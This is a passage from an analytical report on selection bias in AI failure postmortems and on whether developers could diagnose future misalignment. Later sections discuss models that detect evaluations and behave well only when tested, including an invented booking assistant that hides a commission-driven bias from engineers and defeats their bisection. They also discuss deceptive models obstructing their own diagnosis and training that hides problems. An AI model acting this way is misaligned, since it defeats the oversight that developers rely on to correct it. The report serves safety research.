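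Cook's argument is a good reason to keep looking after finding one fault. But it depends on the system having strong defences, and a chatbot may have few against a particular fault. When a faulty server configuration at Anthropic put Thai characters into Claude's answers, the only other fault was the lack of a check that might have caught it. Cook would count the missing check as part of the cause, while the coding rules used here list it separately. If every accident has several causes by definition, then no failure inside or outside the record has a single cause, and the question of overrepresentation is dismissed without examining any cases.

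### When naming one cause is right

People can name one cause without denying that others mattered. The philosopher R. G. Collingwood wrote in 1940 about a car that skids on a bend and overturns. The driver may blame taking the corner too fast, while a road surveyor blames the surface and a car maker blames the design. Each names the factor they could have changed, and all three can be right.

A developer that names a reward signal as the cause of a failure gives useful information, because it controls its rewards and has little control over what is on the internet. If developers name the causes they can change, a record written mostly by developers will consist mostly of those causes. That record will help readers who want to know what can be fixed, but it could mislead them about where failures come from.

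Accounts with many factors have problems too. An author can pad a postmortem with missing tests, hurried reviews and vague instructions without showing that any of them contributed to the failure. Such a list also spreads the blame. Readers who expect complex explanations to fit the evidence better, as Johnson and colleagues describe, may find the padded account more convincing.

A long list of causes can also be impossible to refute. In its fuller account of GPT-4o, OpenAI wrote that each change "may have played a part", which is compatible with nearly any experiment. Its April explanation, an emphasis on short-term feedback, was easier to test. It would have been wrong if OpenAI had retrained the model with less of that emphasis and the model had flattered people just as much. The fuller account is still the better source, because OpenAI had investigated for longer and described its uncertainty,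 not because it lists more causes.

### Telling a useful simplification from a false one

Every short account leaves something out, and the omission matters if it would lead someone to expect the wrong thing. To check, a reader can write down a prediction that follows from the short account but not from the full one, then look for evidence on whether it came true. If the prediction fails, the simplification is false. If there is no evidence, the short account should at least keep the word "may".

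The booking assistant offered flights that had already left, and the short account is that someone removed the date from the system prompt. That was all the engineer needed to know to fix the problem that day. But the account also implies that the assistant will behave well as long as it has the date. The assistant still has instructions never to ask a clarifying question, so if a customer booking for a family of four doesn't give the number of passengers, it guesses and books one seat. Anyone who relied on the short account to design the next version would miss this problem.

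The goblin case shows how much the exact wording of an explanation matters. Mother Jones's description implies that the cause was the Nerdy personality that users could select. GPT-5.5 had the goblin habit without that option, so this version is false. Engadget's version, in which a reward taught the model to favour creatures, is consistent with GPT-5.5's habit, given how early that model's training began.

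Even the version about the reward could mislead someone repairing the next model into thinking that removing the reward would be enough. A new model could pick up the habit without the reward if the fine-tuning data still contained many answers about goblins, so OpenAI also filtered the data.

If the short account of GPT-4o is right, an update with the memory and data changes but without the thumbs signal would not have flattered people. OpenAI has not reported testing this. It did promise to include tests for sycophancy in its release process. Those tests could catch flattery whatever caused it, so OpenAI did not need the right diagnosis to protect its users from a repeat. The diagnosis matters more to someone using the case as evidence about how neural networks fail. Anyone who relied on *M-CARE* or *Invisible Saboteurs* would count the case as a single-cause failure, although OpenAI's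 latest account describes several causes.

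## Estimating the size and direction of the distortion

Single-cause failures are probably easier to diagnose and perhaps more likely to be retold, while publication could favour failures with one cause or with several. These effects multiply, so a strong effect at one stage can outweigh the other two.

### How the stages combine

Suppose people notice N failures, and a share p of them have a single cause. Investigators diagnose a fraction D₁ of the single-cause failures, developers publish a fraction P₁ of those diagnoses, and reporters and researchers retell a fraction R₁ of the published ones. For all other failures, the corresponding fractions are D₀, P₀ and R₀.

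Readers then meet N × p × D₁ × P₁ × R₁ single-cause failures and N × (1 − p) × D₀ × P₀ × R₀ others. Dividing one number by the other cancels N and leaves the odds of a single cause in the record:

odds in the record = p/(1 − p) × (D₁/D₀) × (P₁/P₀) × (R₁/R₀)

The odds are the number of single-cause failures divided by the number of all other failures, so a 30 percent share means odds of 3 to 7, or about 0.43. The table follows 20,000 failures through the stages. All its inputs are invented.

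| Stage | Fraction that passes (single-cause, other) | Single-cause failures | Other failures | Single-cause share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed | – | 6,000 | 14,000 | 30% |
| Diagnosed | 0.8, 0.3 | 4,800 | 4,200 | 53% |
| Published | 0.2, 0.1 | 960 | 420 | 70% |
| Retold | 0.5, 0.25 | 480 | 105 | 82% |

No stage in this example has an extreme bias, but the biases multiply. Investigators are 2.7 times as likely to diagnose a single-cause failure as any other, and a diagnosed single-cause failure is then twice as likely to be published and, once published, twice as likely to be retold. A single-cause failure is therefore 10.7 times as likely as any other to reach the reader. If single-cause failures were truly 5 percent of all failures, they would make up 36 percent of those the reader sees, while a true share of 90 percent would rise only to 99 percent.

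Now suppose that developers fix most simple faults without publishing anything, as the travel company might have done with its yen prices. They publish 2 percent of their single-cause diagnoses and 20 percent of the others, and people retell half of the published accounts of each kind. Diagnosis rates stay the same. Of the 4,800 diagnosed single-cause failures, developers publish 96 and people retell 48. Of the 4,200 others, developers publish 840 and people retell 420. Single-cause failures now make up 10 percent of the accounts readers see, although they are still 30 percent of all failures and still much easier to diagnose.

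Single-cause failures could be underrepresented even if simple causes are easier to find. The direction of the distortion depends on the product of the three ratios, which has to be measured using evidence from outside the record. For example, if 75 percent of recorded failures had a single cause, the true share would be 23 percent if such failures were ten times as likely as others to be recorded, and 90 percent if they were a third as likely.

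The formula also assumes that the record describes every failure correctly. If the accounts of a third of the failures with more than one cause mention only one, the apparent share of single-cause failures rises from 82 to 88 percent in the table's example, and from 10 to 40 percent in the example with silent fixes. In the second example, single-cause failures would appear overrepresented even though the record contains too few of them.

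### How much the unexplained cases could change

Nobody has measured these fractions for neural networks. However, we can calculate a range from an incomplete set of cases by assuming the most extreme answers for the cases without a known cause.

Gunawi and colleagues collected 597 cloud outages, 355 of which had no public cause. Upgrades contributed to 54 of the 242 explained outages, or 22 percent. Their share of all 597 could be anywhere from 9 percent, if none of the unexplained outages involved an upgrade, to 69 percent (409 outages), if all of them did. The 22 percent figure is right for the whole set only if upgrades were as common among the unexplained outages as among the explained ones.

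For every type of cause, the gap between the two limits equals the share of outages with no public cause, just under 60 percent. Natural disasters, which received only nine labels, could have contributed to anywhere from 2 to 61 percent of the outages. Few people would believe the upper figure, because an earthquake or a lightning strike is hard to keep out of the news, but that judgment comes from outside knowledge, not the data.

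Milder assumptions narrow the range. If upgrades were between half and twice as common among the unexplained outages as among the explained ones, they contributed to 16 to 36 percent of all outages. Readers can then judge whether that factor of two is reasonable.

The labels are an even weaker guide to the number of causes. The 242 explained outages received 340 labels, 98 more than one each, so at most 98 outages had more than one label and at least 144 had only one. That minimum is 60 percent of the explained outages but only 24 percent of all 597, and the true share could be far higher because the other 355 are unexplained. A single label can also cover more than one fault. In one outage, a service's core network switch and its backup failed at the same time. Both faults belong under "network", though the service would presumably have survived either failure alone.

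### Training runs that stopped

Training large models produces something close to a cohort, a list of failures recorded before anyone knows their causes. When a training job stops, engineers have to restart it, and the interruption goes into the logs whatever its cause.

An early example is Meta's record of training OPT-175B, a 2022 language model. According to *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures*, a 2024 survey, Meta documented more than 40 interruptions in two weeks on 992 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips most developers use to train models. Meta attributed the interruptions to hardware, infrastructure and other external factors.

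*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives exact counts for a much larger run, which had 466 interruptions in 54 days of training on up to 16,384 GPUs. Of these, 47 were planned, for purposes such as firmware upgrades. Meta attributed about 78 percent of the 419 unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, and 58.7 percent to GPU problems in particular. Because the 78 percent includes suspected problems, it does not show how many causes anyone tested. Automated systems handled all but three of the interruptions without significant human help. When a job resumes on other machines, people have less reason to find out what went wrong on the original one.

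Hardware is less prominent in other samples. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) used logs from two computing clusters, including logs of 1,322 pretraining tasks. An automated system identified the causes of failures, and the researchers checked and corrected its results by hand. Most failures were of types that engineers often fixed by revising code. Meta's figures describe one long run of a finished program, while one of these clusters mostly ran short tests of models and also ran debugging jobs. Even a complete list of failures can mislead readers about systems it doesn't cover.

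*L4* (2025) collected 428 reports of failed training jobs from one computing platform between May 2023 and April 2024, and reached a consensus on how to categorise all of them. The jobs were large, averaging 941 chips each. This suggests that engineers can say something about the cause of nearly every crash, but people can agree on a category for a report without anyone having confirmed the cause.

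Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a smaller cluster in more detail. Lablup, which makes software for managing AI clusters, recorded 17 failures in 55 days on 504 GPUs. Ten came with an error code from the GPU's driver, and in two, a machine was unreachable over the network. The remaining five, or 29 percent, went into a category called "others", which included drops in performance.

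Lablup's count depends partly on which faults produce error codes. Some, such as a failed network card or a slow connection between a GPU and its host, produce no code of this kind. Connections between GPUs were the most common source of failure at Lablup, while memory errors were the most common at ByteDance, which monitored more parts of the system. Lablup attributes the difference partly to differences in monitoring. Error codes also mostly identify what broke rather than why. For instance, "GPU fell off the bus" means only that the computer lost contact with the GPU.

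The faults without codes are more like a chatbot's gradual decline. Some of Lablup's machines kept working but slowed down, and because every machine in a training job waits for the slowest, one slow machine could delay all the rest. The operators noticed only by comparing the speeds of different sessions. They often left a slow machine out of the next job, which solved the problem without a diagnosis. Three of the 63 machines account for more than half of all such exclusions.

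Lablup also describes a failure that needed a combination of conditions. Reading and writing stored data became a bottleneck when 60 machines trained together, but tests with two to four machines had shown no sign of it. Five organisations, including the storage supplier and the model's developer, found the cause by sharing one set of measurements. Lablup believes no single team could have isolated it.

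None of these sources gives the share of failures with a single cause, because they sort failures by the component or type of fault involved. A failure listed under one category may still have had several interacting causes. For example, according to the survey, heat in a server room can cause GPU memory errors, so an interruption filed under "GPU memory" may have required both a weak chip and a hot room.

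Interrupted training is also easier to explain than misbehaviour. A crash is unmistakable and has an exact time, and engineers can swap the suspected part and see whether the job runs. A change in a model's personality has none of these advantages. If even some GPU cluster failures end up in a category called "others", a larger share of behavioural failures probably goes unexplained. During the Llama 3 run, Meta noticed that training speed varied by 1 to 2 percent over the day because warmer midday air affected the GPUs. No job stopped, so a list of interruptions would omit this effect.

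### How many deep-learning bugs can be reproduced

Studies of programming mistakes in neural network software come somewhat closer to studying behavioural failures. Some of these mistakes are "silent bugs", which produce no error message and only make a model learn slowly or answer inaccurately. Researchers find the bugs on GitHub or Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and try to reproduce them.

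Two studies of bug reproducibility reached very different results. Shah, Rahman and Khomh (2024), in *Towards Enhancing the Reproducibility of Deep Learning Bugs*, reproduced 148 of 165 bugs, or 90 percent. Morovati, Nikanjam and colleagues (2022), in *Bugs in Machine Learning-based Systems*, judged that only about 5 percent of the GitHub bugs and 3 percent of the Stack Overflow bugs they reviewed were reproducible.

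Most of this difference probably comes from how the researchers chose their bugs. Shah and colleagues used a Stack Overflow post only if it contained code and an answer that the asker had accepted as the solution, because they wanted to be sure that somebody had already reproduced and fixed the problem. Of the 668 bugs they sampled from, 100 came from a collection of bugs that Morovati and colleagues had been able to reproduce. A 90 percent success rate with such bugs is weak evidence about bugs that nobody ever solved.

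The low figures have the opposite problem. Morovati and colleagues rejected bugs for reasons unrelated to how hard they were to explain, such as an old version of Python or a non-English description. They rejected all 169 bugs in one earlier collection for such reasons.

Morovati and colleagues' data also show how many posts a study can lose by requiring a known solution. They began with about 50,000 posts on TensorFlow and 38,000 on Keras, two toolkits for building neural networks. Fewer than four in ten had an accepted answer. Many of the discarded posts were probably general questions or duplicates, but problems that nobody could solve were discarded too.

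Collections of bugs for testing repair tools are designed to include only bugs with known fixes. Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2024), in *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, examined five such collections, accepting a collection only if it supplied both the faulty and the corrected program. They reasoned that without a fix, a reported issue can't be claimed as a real fault. This rule is sensible for testing repair tools, but it excludes unexplained failures, so using these collections to estimate how often bugs have identifiable causes would give a figure of 100 percent.

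Even the bugs with known fixes were often poor copies of the originals. Jahangirova and colleagues checked whether the faulty code, the fix and the training data matched the original report, and whether the data were realistic. Only 47 of the 305 faults they could assess passed every check. After relaxing the data rules for one type of bug, they tried to reproduce 90 faults and succeeded with 49 (54 percent). They also found that 34 of the 52 faults in one collection came from the same sources as faults in another, so a reader who added up the collections would count those faults twice.

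Reproducing a bug does not show that it had only one cause. For silent bugs, Shah and colleagues ran each program five times and counted the bug as reproduced if the average score came within 5 percent of the one in the original report. A match shows that the failure occurs under those conditions. To learn whether one mistake was enough to produce it, they would have needed to add that mistake alone to a working program. That would usually be feasible, since they ran their tests on a desktop computer and allowed an hour for each attempt before a colleague tried.

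### Reading causes out of news reports

News archives contain far more failures than any of these collections, and language models can now read them at little cost. *FAIL* (Anandayuvaraj, Tewari and colleagues, 2024) searched 11 news outlets for software failures between 2010 and 2022. It used a language model to discard roughly a third of the articles about failures because they lacked enough detail for analysis. The remaining 4,184 articles described 2,457 incidents.

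In the resulting database, the model found contributing factors from the system's design in 95 percent of incidents and from its operation in 75 percent, so at least 70 percent of incidents had both. This is evidence against the idea that public accounts mostly reduce failures to one cause. However, the incidents involve software in general, and some contributing factors, such as a slow response by the company's staff, may be ones that the coding rules used here would list separately as missed checks.

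GPT-3.5's mistakes probably made the incidents look simpler than they were. On a test set of 31 incidents, it missed 11 percent of the software causes that two human analysts had found, and 32 percent of the other causes, such as management decisions. A current model would probably miss fewer, but it still couldn't recover causes that reporters left out, and news articles describe visible effects better than hidden causes.

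Even the human analysts often disagreed about causes, and any estimate of the single-cause share depends on identifying them. The analysts agreed completely on when incidents had happened, but on only 58 percent of the facts about software causes and 40 percent of those about other causes.

### A study that could measure the distortion

Researchers would need a cohort of failures at one or more AI developers to find the true share and the three ratios. Software research offers few examples to follow. Amusuo, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Reflections on Software Failure Analysis*, reviewed 52 studies of software failures and found that only three covered proprietary software. Most failures in this record come from proprietary models, so the developers would have to cooperate.

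The researchers and the developer would first agree on what counts as a failure, perhaps any unintended change in a model's behaviour that staff learn of through complaints, monitoring or routine tests. Before anyone investigates a failure, whoever noticed it would record the date, how they noticed it, how serious it seems and what the model is doing wrong. This description would stay fixed, so that nobody could later redefine the failure to suit the cause they found. If there were too many failures to follow, the researchers would choose some at random.

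They would then follow each failure for a fixed period, perhaps a year, even if it disappeared. GPT-4's laziness, for example, would enter the cohort in late 2023 and be recorded as unexplained at the end, however well the new version of the model behaved. They would classify and grade the other cases the same way as the failures in the earlier table.

Two people should classify every case independently, without knowing whether the developer has published it. Amusuo and colleagues found that only 19 of the 52 studies had several people analyse the data independently, and that only one used an established method for finding root causes. Practice improves agreement between classifiers. Shah and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is zero when two people agree no more often than by chance and 100 percent when they always agree. Their score rose from 54.5 percent on the first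 ten bugs to 89.1 percent on the next ten, after two meetings about the disagreements.

However, the practice set has to be large enough. The two analysts in Anandayuvaraj and colleagues' study agreed on 49 percent of their classifications in the first round and 90 percent in the sixth, but that round had only three incidents. On the full set of 31 incidents, they agreed on 81 percent. Two coders can also agree and both be wrong if the developer's notes leave out a cause.

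The date of each diagnosis matters too, because simple causes may be found sooner. Suppose a cohort contains 60 single-cause failures and 40 others. After a month, investigators have explained 45 of the single-cause failures and 10 of the others, so 82 percent of the explained failures have a single cause. After a year they have explained 54 and 30, and the figure has fallen to 64 percent, close to the true 60. A similar trend in real data would suggest that quick postmortems overstate the single-cause share, and that failures still unexplained after a year are less likely than the explained ones to have a single cause.

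To calculate how much more likely investigators are to diagnose a single-cause failure, researchers studying a cohort need to know how many of the undiagnosed failures had a single cause. Waiting longer won't be enough to find out. One solution is to choose some of the undiagnosed failures at random and investigate them much more thoroughly, with extra staff and computing time. If 12 of 20 such failures turned out to have a single cause, 60% would be a fair but rough estimate for the rest.

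The researchers could also plant known faults in test copies of the system, including some that cause failures alone and some that do so only in pairs, and count how many of each kind the investigators find. Unlike the random selection, this would give the diagnosis ratio directly, but only for the kinds of fault the researchers thought to plant.

Publication and retelling are easier to measure because the researchers already know the type of each diagnosed failure. They would only have to check which cases the developer published and which ones reporters and later papers mentioned.

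Such a study would need only about 100 randomly chosen failures to estimate the single-cause share to within ten percentage points, if chance were the only source of error. Unexplained cases could add more uncertainty. If 30 of the 100 remained unexplained and nobody investigated a random sample of them, the single-cause share could lie anywhere in a 30-point range, even before allowing for chance. It would therefore be better to investigate 100 failures thoroughly than 1,000 superficially.

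### Whether reporting laws would supply the data

Some laws now require AI developers to report incidents. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, developers of frontier models (those trained with the most computing power) must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it.

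The short deadline is useful because many reports will arrive before the developer knows the cause. But the law requires only basic facts, such as the date, the reason the incident qualifies and a short description. The developer does not have to name a cause or report again when it finds one. From 2027 the office is to publish anonymised summaries, which would not let outsiders follow individual cases.

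The law also covers very few failures. The critical safety incidents it covers include injuries and deaths that result from losing control of a model, and cases in which a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. None of the seven failures classified earlier would clearly have qualified.

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to providing a cohort. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice under the Act calls for a description of the chain of events, a root cause analysis that covers contributing factors, and updates until the developer has resolved the incident. Regulators who received such reports could see which incidents remained unexplained, but the reports do not go to the public. The Act also defines a serious incident by its harm, such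 as a death or a major disruption of critical infrastructure, so this list, too, would omit nearly all the failures discussed here.

Serious incidents are the hardest for companies to keep quiet, so even complete data on them would reveal little about problems that developers fix without disclosing them. Those fixes appear only in developers' internal logs, such as the one that OpenAI's new scheme for reporting misalignment could produce.

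## What the record supports about diagnosing future misalignment

Developers have traced many neural network failures to their causes. Anyone who reads one successful postmortem after another will be inclined to conclude that if a future model turns out to be misaligned, developers will probably be able to trace the cause of that too. Few people state this argument explicitly, but safety plans that depend on catching and correcting misaligned models will work only if something like its conclusion is true.

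The argument relies on two inferences, one from the recorded failures to all the failures people have noticed, and one from those past failures to future ones. Either could be wrong even if the other is right. Developers might have explained nearly everything that has gone wrong so far and still be baffled by a new kind of failure. Or future failures might closely resemble past ones, but past failures as a whole might have been much harder to explain than the recorded ones.

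### From recorded failures to all past failures

Suppose an optimist believes that 80 percent of the failures noticed so far were diagnosable, meaning that investigators could find the cause with the access, tools and time they had. A pessimist puts the figure at 20 percent. Both assume that investigators explain every diagnosable failure. The optimist and the pessimist read three published postmortems and find all three convincing.

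Three postmortems give neither the optimist nor the pessimist much reason to change their mind. If people noticed 30 failures, the optimist would expect 24 explanations and the pessimist six. The chance of at least three explanations is almost 100 percent if the optimist is right and 96 percent if the pessimist is right, so the postmortems favour the optimist by only about 1.05 to 1. More postmortems would be similarly weak evidence if nobody knew how many failures had gone unexplained.

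Now suppose the two follow ten failures from the day somebody noticed them, as in a cohort, and investigators explain three. To compare the two beliefs, divide the probability of this result under the pessimist's figure by its probability under the optimist's:

(0.2³ × 0.8⁷) ÷ (0.8³ × 0.2⁷) = 4⁴ = 256

The result is 256 times as likely if the pessimist is right as it is if the optimist is right. Someone who started out thinking the optimist 99 times as likely to be right would now think the pessimist about 2.6 times as likely to be right. The three explanations could be the same ones as before, and all the new information comes from the seven failures that nobody explained.

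Ten cases are still too few to estimate the rate precisely. If a third person had guessed 50 percent, the result would favour the pessimist's guess over theirs by only 1.7 to 1.

The calculation also assumes that the ten cases are independent. Suppose all seven unexplained failures occurred in one model whose training logs the company had deleted. All seven would then be unexplained for the same reason. Counting them as a single case leaves three explained failures and one unexplained, which favours the optimist by 16 to 1. Real failures are likely to be connected in this way, because one developer's models share data, tools and staff. Anyone who reports a diagnosis rate should therefore also report how many models and developers the cases came from.

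### From past failures to future ones

Even a perfectly measured diagnosis rate depends on the mix of failures that occurred. In the earlier invented example of 20,000 failures, three in ten had a single cause. Investigators diagnosed 80 percent of those and 30 percent of the others, or 45 percent overall. If only one in ten future failures had a single cause, equally skilled investigators would diagnose 35 percent overall.

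Misalignment could have more diffuse causes than past failures did, and those would be harder to trace. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on fictitious facts, so they knew which documents had taught a model each fact. Attribution consistently got worse when the training data contained redundant documents or distractors. They also found that the relevant evidence was usually in a small part of a document, and that standard methods obscured it by averaging over the whole text. The averaging looks fixable, but the redundancy may not be. A tendency to deceive people could come from thousands of documents that each teach much the same thing, and it is less clearly defined than a made-up fact.

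Different attribution methods can also disagree. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one type of method may give an incomplete picture, and that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make. If one method traced a failure to a small dataset and another traced it to most of pretraining, even a developer acting in good faith would have a reason to prefer the first answer, because it would be more practical to act on.

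However, nobody has shown that future misalignment will have diffuse causes. Fine-tuning on one narrow dataset can cause emergent misalignment, and that is about as discrete as a training cause gets. The filtered-pretraining experiments described earlier suggest that text spread across the pretraining data matters too. Both kinds of cause exist, but their proportions are unknown.

A misaligned model could also make its own diagnosis harder. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a network) at Google DeepMind, notes in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that models can already tell when someone is evaluating them. For example, the travel company's booking assistant might learn to steer customers towards hotels that pay a commission, but behave correctly when it recognises an engineer's test account. If the engineers bisect the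 last 64 changes, every version they test will appear to work, so they will search the later half each time and, after six tests, blame change 64, whatever it was. They would discover the mistake only if they tested the current version the same way and saw that it passes too.

None of the failures classified earlier involved a model that behaves differently when watched. The goblins appeared in ordinary traffic, and a compiler does not try to avoid detection. A method that worked on those failures may therefore be much less reliable on such a model.

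Researchers have some ways to respond when a model notices that it is being tested. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk published in December 2025, Nanda draws on Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet, where simple activation steering (directly changing a model's internal activity while it runs) was more effective than more complex methods. If investigators could use steering to stop a model from noticing tests, they could go back to using ordinary tests, but they would need some way to check that the steering had worked.

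### When the diagnosis comes late

OpenAI clearly saw its models' goblin habit in November 2025 but didn't publish an explanation until 29 April 2026, more than five months later. The habit may have started earlier, and GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI found the cause.

Most of the delay seems to have occurred because OpenAI wasn't alarmed in November, not because the problem was difficult. A company would presumably move faster if the early signs looked dangerous, but the first signs of misalignment might look as trivial as a few goblins.

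Whether a diagnosis comes too late depends on how quickly a company builds new models. Suppose a company starts training a model every three months, reuses data from the previous one, and takes five months to diagnose a fault. One or two new models will start training before the diagnosis is finished. If the company doubles its pace without getting faster at diagnosis, three or four will. Better tools could shorten diagnosis, but faster development could offset the improvement.

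The late diagnosis did OpenAI little harm, because a goblin in an answer hurts nobody. A delay would matter far more if the faulty model were doing important work in the meantime, especially if it were helping with the investigation. OpenAI used Codex to help compare its model's answers, which is reasonable when the agent's worst known fault is mentioning trolls too often. If the agent were willing to deceive its developers, they would have to compare the answers some other way or check every step.

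### Reasons to expect diagnosis to work

Some reasons for optimism about diagnosing future misalignment hold regardless of how the recorded cases were selected. One confirmed diagnosis proves that people can sometimes trace a network's behaviour to its cause, even if many other cases were never solved. Attribution has also become cheaper, as the $30 search through preference data showed. And a developer can inspect logs, training data and old versions of a model that outsiders never see.

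*Putting up Bumpers* (2025), by Sam Bowman of Anthropic, bases a safety plan on these advantages. The developer fine-tunes a model and audits it with many different methods. If it finds signs of misalignment, it quickly tries to find the approximate cause, rewinds the training as far as necessary, changes something and trains again. Bowman thinks that within a reasonably small number of attempts, this is fairly likely to produce a model that shows no more warning signs and really is aligned, though he calls this a hypothesis.

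To find the cause, the developer might read reinforcement learning logs, look through training data, test versions saved at different points in training, or run small new experiments. In easy cases, Bowman expects the remedy to be as simple as redesigning a reward or removing a batch of badly labelled data. The standard for a diagnosis in his plan is lower than the standard for a "confirmed" cause in this report. The developer only has to learn enough to treat the cause instead of masking the first symptoms, and then tests the guess by retraining the model.

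Bowman also writes that when Anthropic has seen misalignment, it has generally come from "contingent, understandable errors in our training strategies". This deserves more weight than an outsider's impression from postmortems, because somebody inside a company also knows about failures it never published. But the difficulty of diagnosis could still have shaped his impression, because people recognise an error as understandable only after they have understood it, and failures that nobody understood are easier to forget.

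Bowman observes that there had been essentially no natural cases of misalignment that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. A similar doubt applies here, because if testing had missed such a case, he would probably not know about it. He adds that it is not clear the pattern should continue.

In an online thread, Bowman described a case that fits his view. A problem had persisted after fairly substantial safety training, and a colleague then pointed out that the team seemed to have forgotten to include a dataset it had prepared in advance. Bowman concluded that the problem was, "at least in part, a typo in a configuration file". A typo is a discrete cause, but the missing data presumably explains only why the training did not remove the problem, not where the problem came from. If a later model had the same tendency and the file was correct, the developer would still have to find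 the problem's origin.

Dario Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, is more ambitious about the tools. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he hopes for an "MRI for AI", a scan of a model's internals that would very probably reveal a wide range of faults, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He would bet strongly on having one within five to ten years, and says Anthropic aims to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. His evidence includes the auditing game in which several teams found a planted flaw.

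Amodei writes that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features, patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, in a medium-sized commercial model. But he thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more. If the medium-sized model has at least that many, Anthropic had found about 3 percent of them or less. Amodei also worries that very powerful systems could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, before the scan is ready.

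A working scan would help more with noticing faults than with explaining them. A real MRI can show a doctor a tumour without showing why the patient developed it. A developer would still have to trace the fault to something in the training to keep it out of the next model.

### Reasons for doubt

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth (2022) considers the loop of trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and trying again. He thinks that if this loop works for AI, humanity probably survives, so the cases worth worrying about are mainly those in which it fails. If he is right, even an accurate list of diagnosed failures would offer limited comfort, because it would include only problems that somebody noticed.

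Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on his dashboard. The programmers stop the software from reporting errors, and the customers have as many problems as before. He argues that training a model on human ratings works the same way, because it rewards whatever looks good to the raters. A developer that trains against a visible problem without "addressing root causes" might only make it harder to notice.

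People may also not know what to look for, and they can't diagnose a failure that nobody has connected with the product. Wentworth's example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly. No laboratory test of the fuel would have revealed the damage it did, because the damage took decades of widespread use.

These are analogies, and Wentworth does not measure how often training hides a problem rather than removes it. GPT-4o fits his argument poorly. OpenAI thought that a reward based on users' ratings had probably made the model's flattery worse, but the flattery was so visible that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Still, a problem that ratings had hidden would be missing from the record, so the visible cases can't show how common hidden ones are.

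*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) replies that this approach will probably fail but that nobody can know it will. It considers developers who have a roughly human-level AI that mostly accepts correction, and who try to improve it step by step. It estimates a 25 percent chance of ruin from a sudden jump in ability, 50 percent from deception and 70 percent from confusion about what the developers want. The chance of escaping all three is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11 percent.

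The essay presents these numbers as tentative, and they assume that the three dangers are independent. If the dangers tended to affect the same projects, the chance of escaping all three could be as high as 30 percent. With either figure, the essay's forecast is close to Wentworth's, so the main disagreement is about how sure anyone can be.

A critic in the comments objected that people often measure something easy as a proxy for something hard, and usually fail to measure what they think they are measuring. This objection also applies to diagnosis. An investigator could correctly confirm why a model gives bad answers on a test and learn little about why it would misbehave elsewhere. The essay's answer is that passing many varied tests must count for something, as it does when a teacher decides that a student knows algebra. That seems right unless the model can detect which situations are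 tests, which would make the inference much less secure.

Nanda doubts that any known approach, whether it examines a model's internals or only its behaviour, will provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence. He suggests a 99.9 percent chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough standard of reliability. One reason for his doubt is that researchers who look for deception inside a network and find none can't be sure they didn't miss it.

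This is mostly an argument about noticing misalignment. Once someone has caught a model deceiving people, investigators can look for the source of the deception and no longer have to prove that there is none. Bowman also limits his confidence to early systems at about the level of a human expert, and Nanda agrees that such systems should be far easier to evaluate and control. They could both be right if the tools work on those systems but not on later ones.

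Readers who replied to *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* disagreed about how much understanding is necessary. One argued that developers only need to know whether each generation of models is more or less deceptive than the last. Another said that the best explanations so far account for only about 20 to 50 percent of the tiny parts of a model they try to explain. A third, who had experience in neuroscience, warned that easier experiments and full access to a network's activity would not remove the basic problems that have held neuroscience back. This reply weakens the argument from developers' access, since a company can have every log and internal measurement and still not know what they mean.

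Nanda has since given up on more of the original goal. Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision of interpretability is probably dead, because he sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AIs are thinking. Nanda's team now prefers work it can check on current models. He still wants to explain particular cases. In the interview, he says that real examples of long-feared behaviour have begun to appear, and that he wants to use interpretability to find out whether they should concern us. That aim is more modest than certifying that a model has no hidden faults, and much closer to what past diagnoses achieved.

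### Whether a fix needs a diagnosis

Developers have often fixed models without finding the cause of the problem. OpenAI ended GPT-4o's flattery by restoring the previous version, and it released a GPT-4 Turbo that was less likely to leave tasks unfinished without naming a cause. If developers could always fix models this way, the difficulty of diagnosing misalignment would matter much less.

The best evidence that it can work comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The study had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 reduce ten failures in small open models, including sycophancy, deception, power seeking and invented claims. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received scores on three to five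 tests of the failure. It then tried again, and could see what the other agents had tried.

For all ten failures, the top-scoring method improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and nearly always reduced the bad behaviour in longer conversations with an automated auditor. These results make it less likely that the agents had only taught the models to pass particular tests. When agents optimised for a single test, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

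Chen and colleagues did not ask the agents to locate causes, and their main text describes no attempt to do so. The agents started from a description of the bad behaviour and the model's scores, without a theory of how its original training had gone wrong. For sycophancy, 98 percent of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which could work whatever had made the model sycophantic. The travel company could likewise train its assistant on fair hotel descriptions without identifying the reviews that had taught it the bias.

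Previous knowledge still helped in a test on sycophancy, where removing the initial literature review reduced the best method's score from 29.4 to 20.7 percent. On this scale, zero is the original model and 100 is perfect behaviour. The comparison used only one run with the review and one without. Even the higher score is far from 100, so a problem described as "mitigated" can remain largely unsolved.

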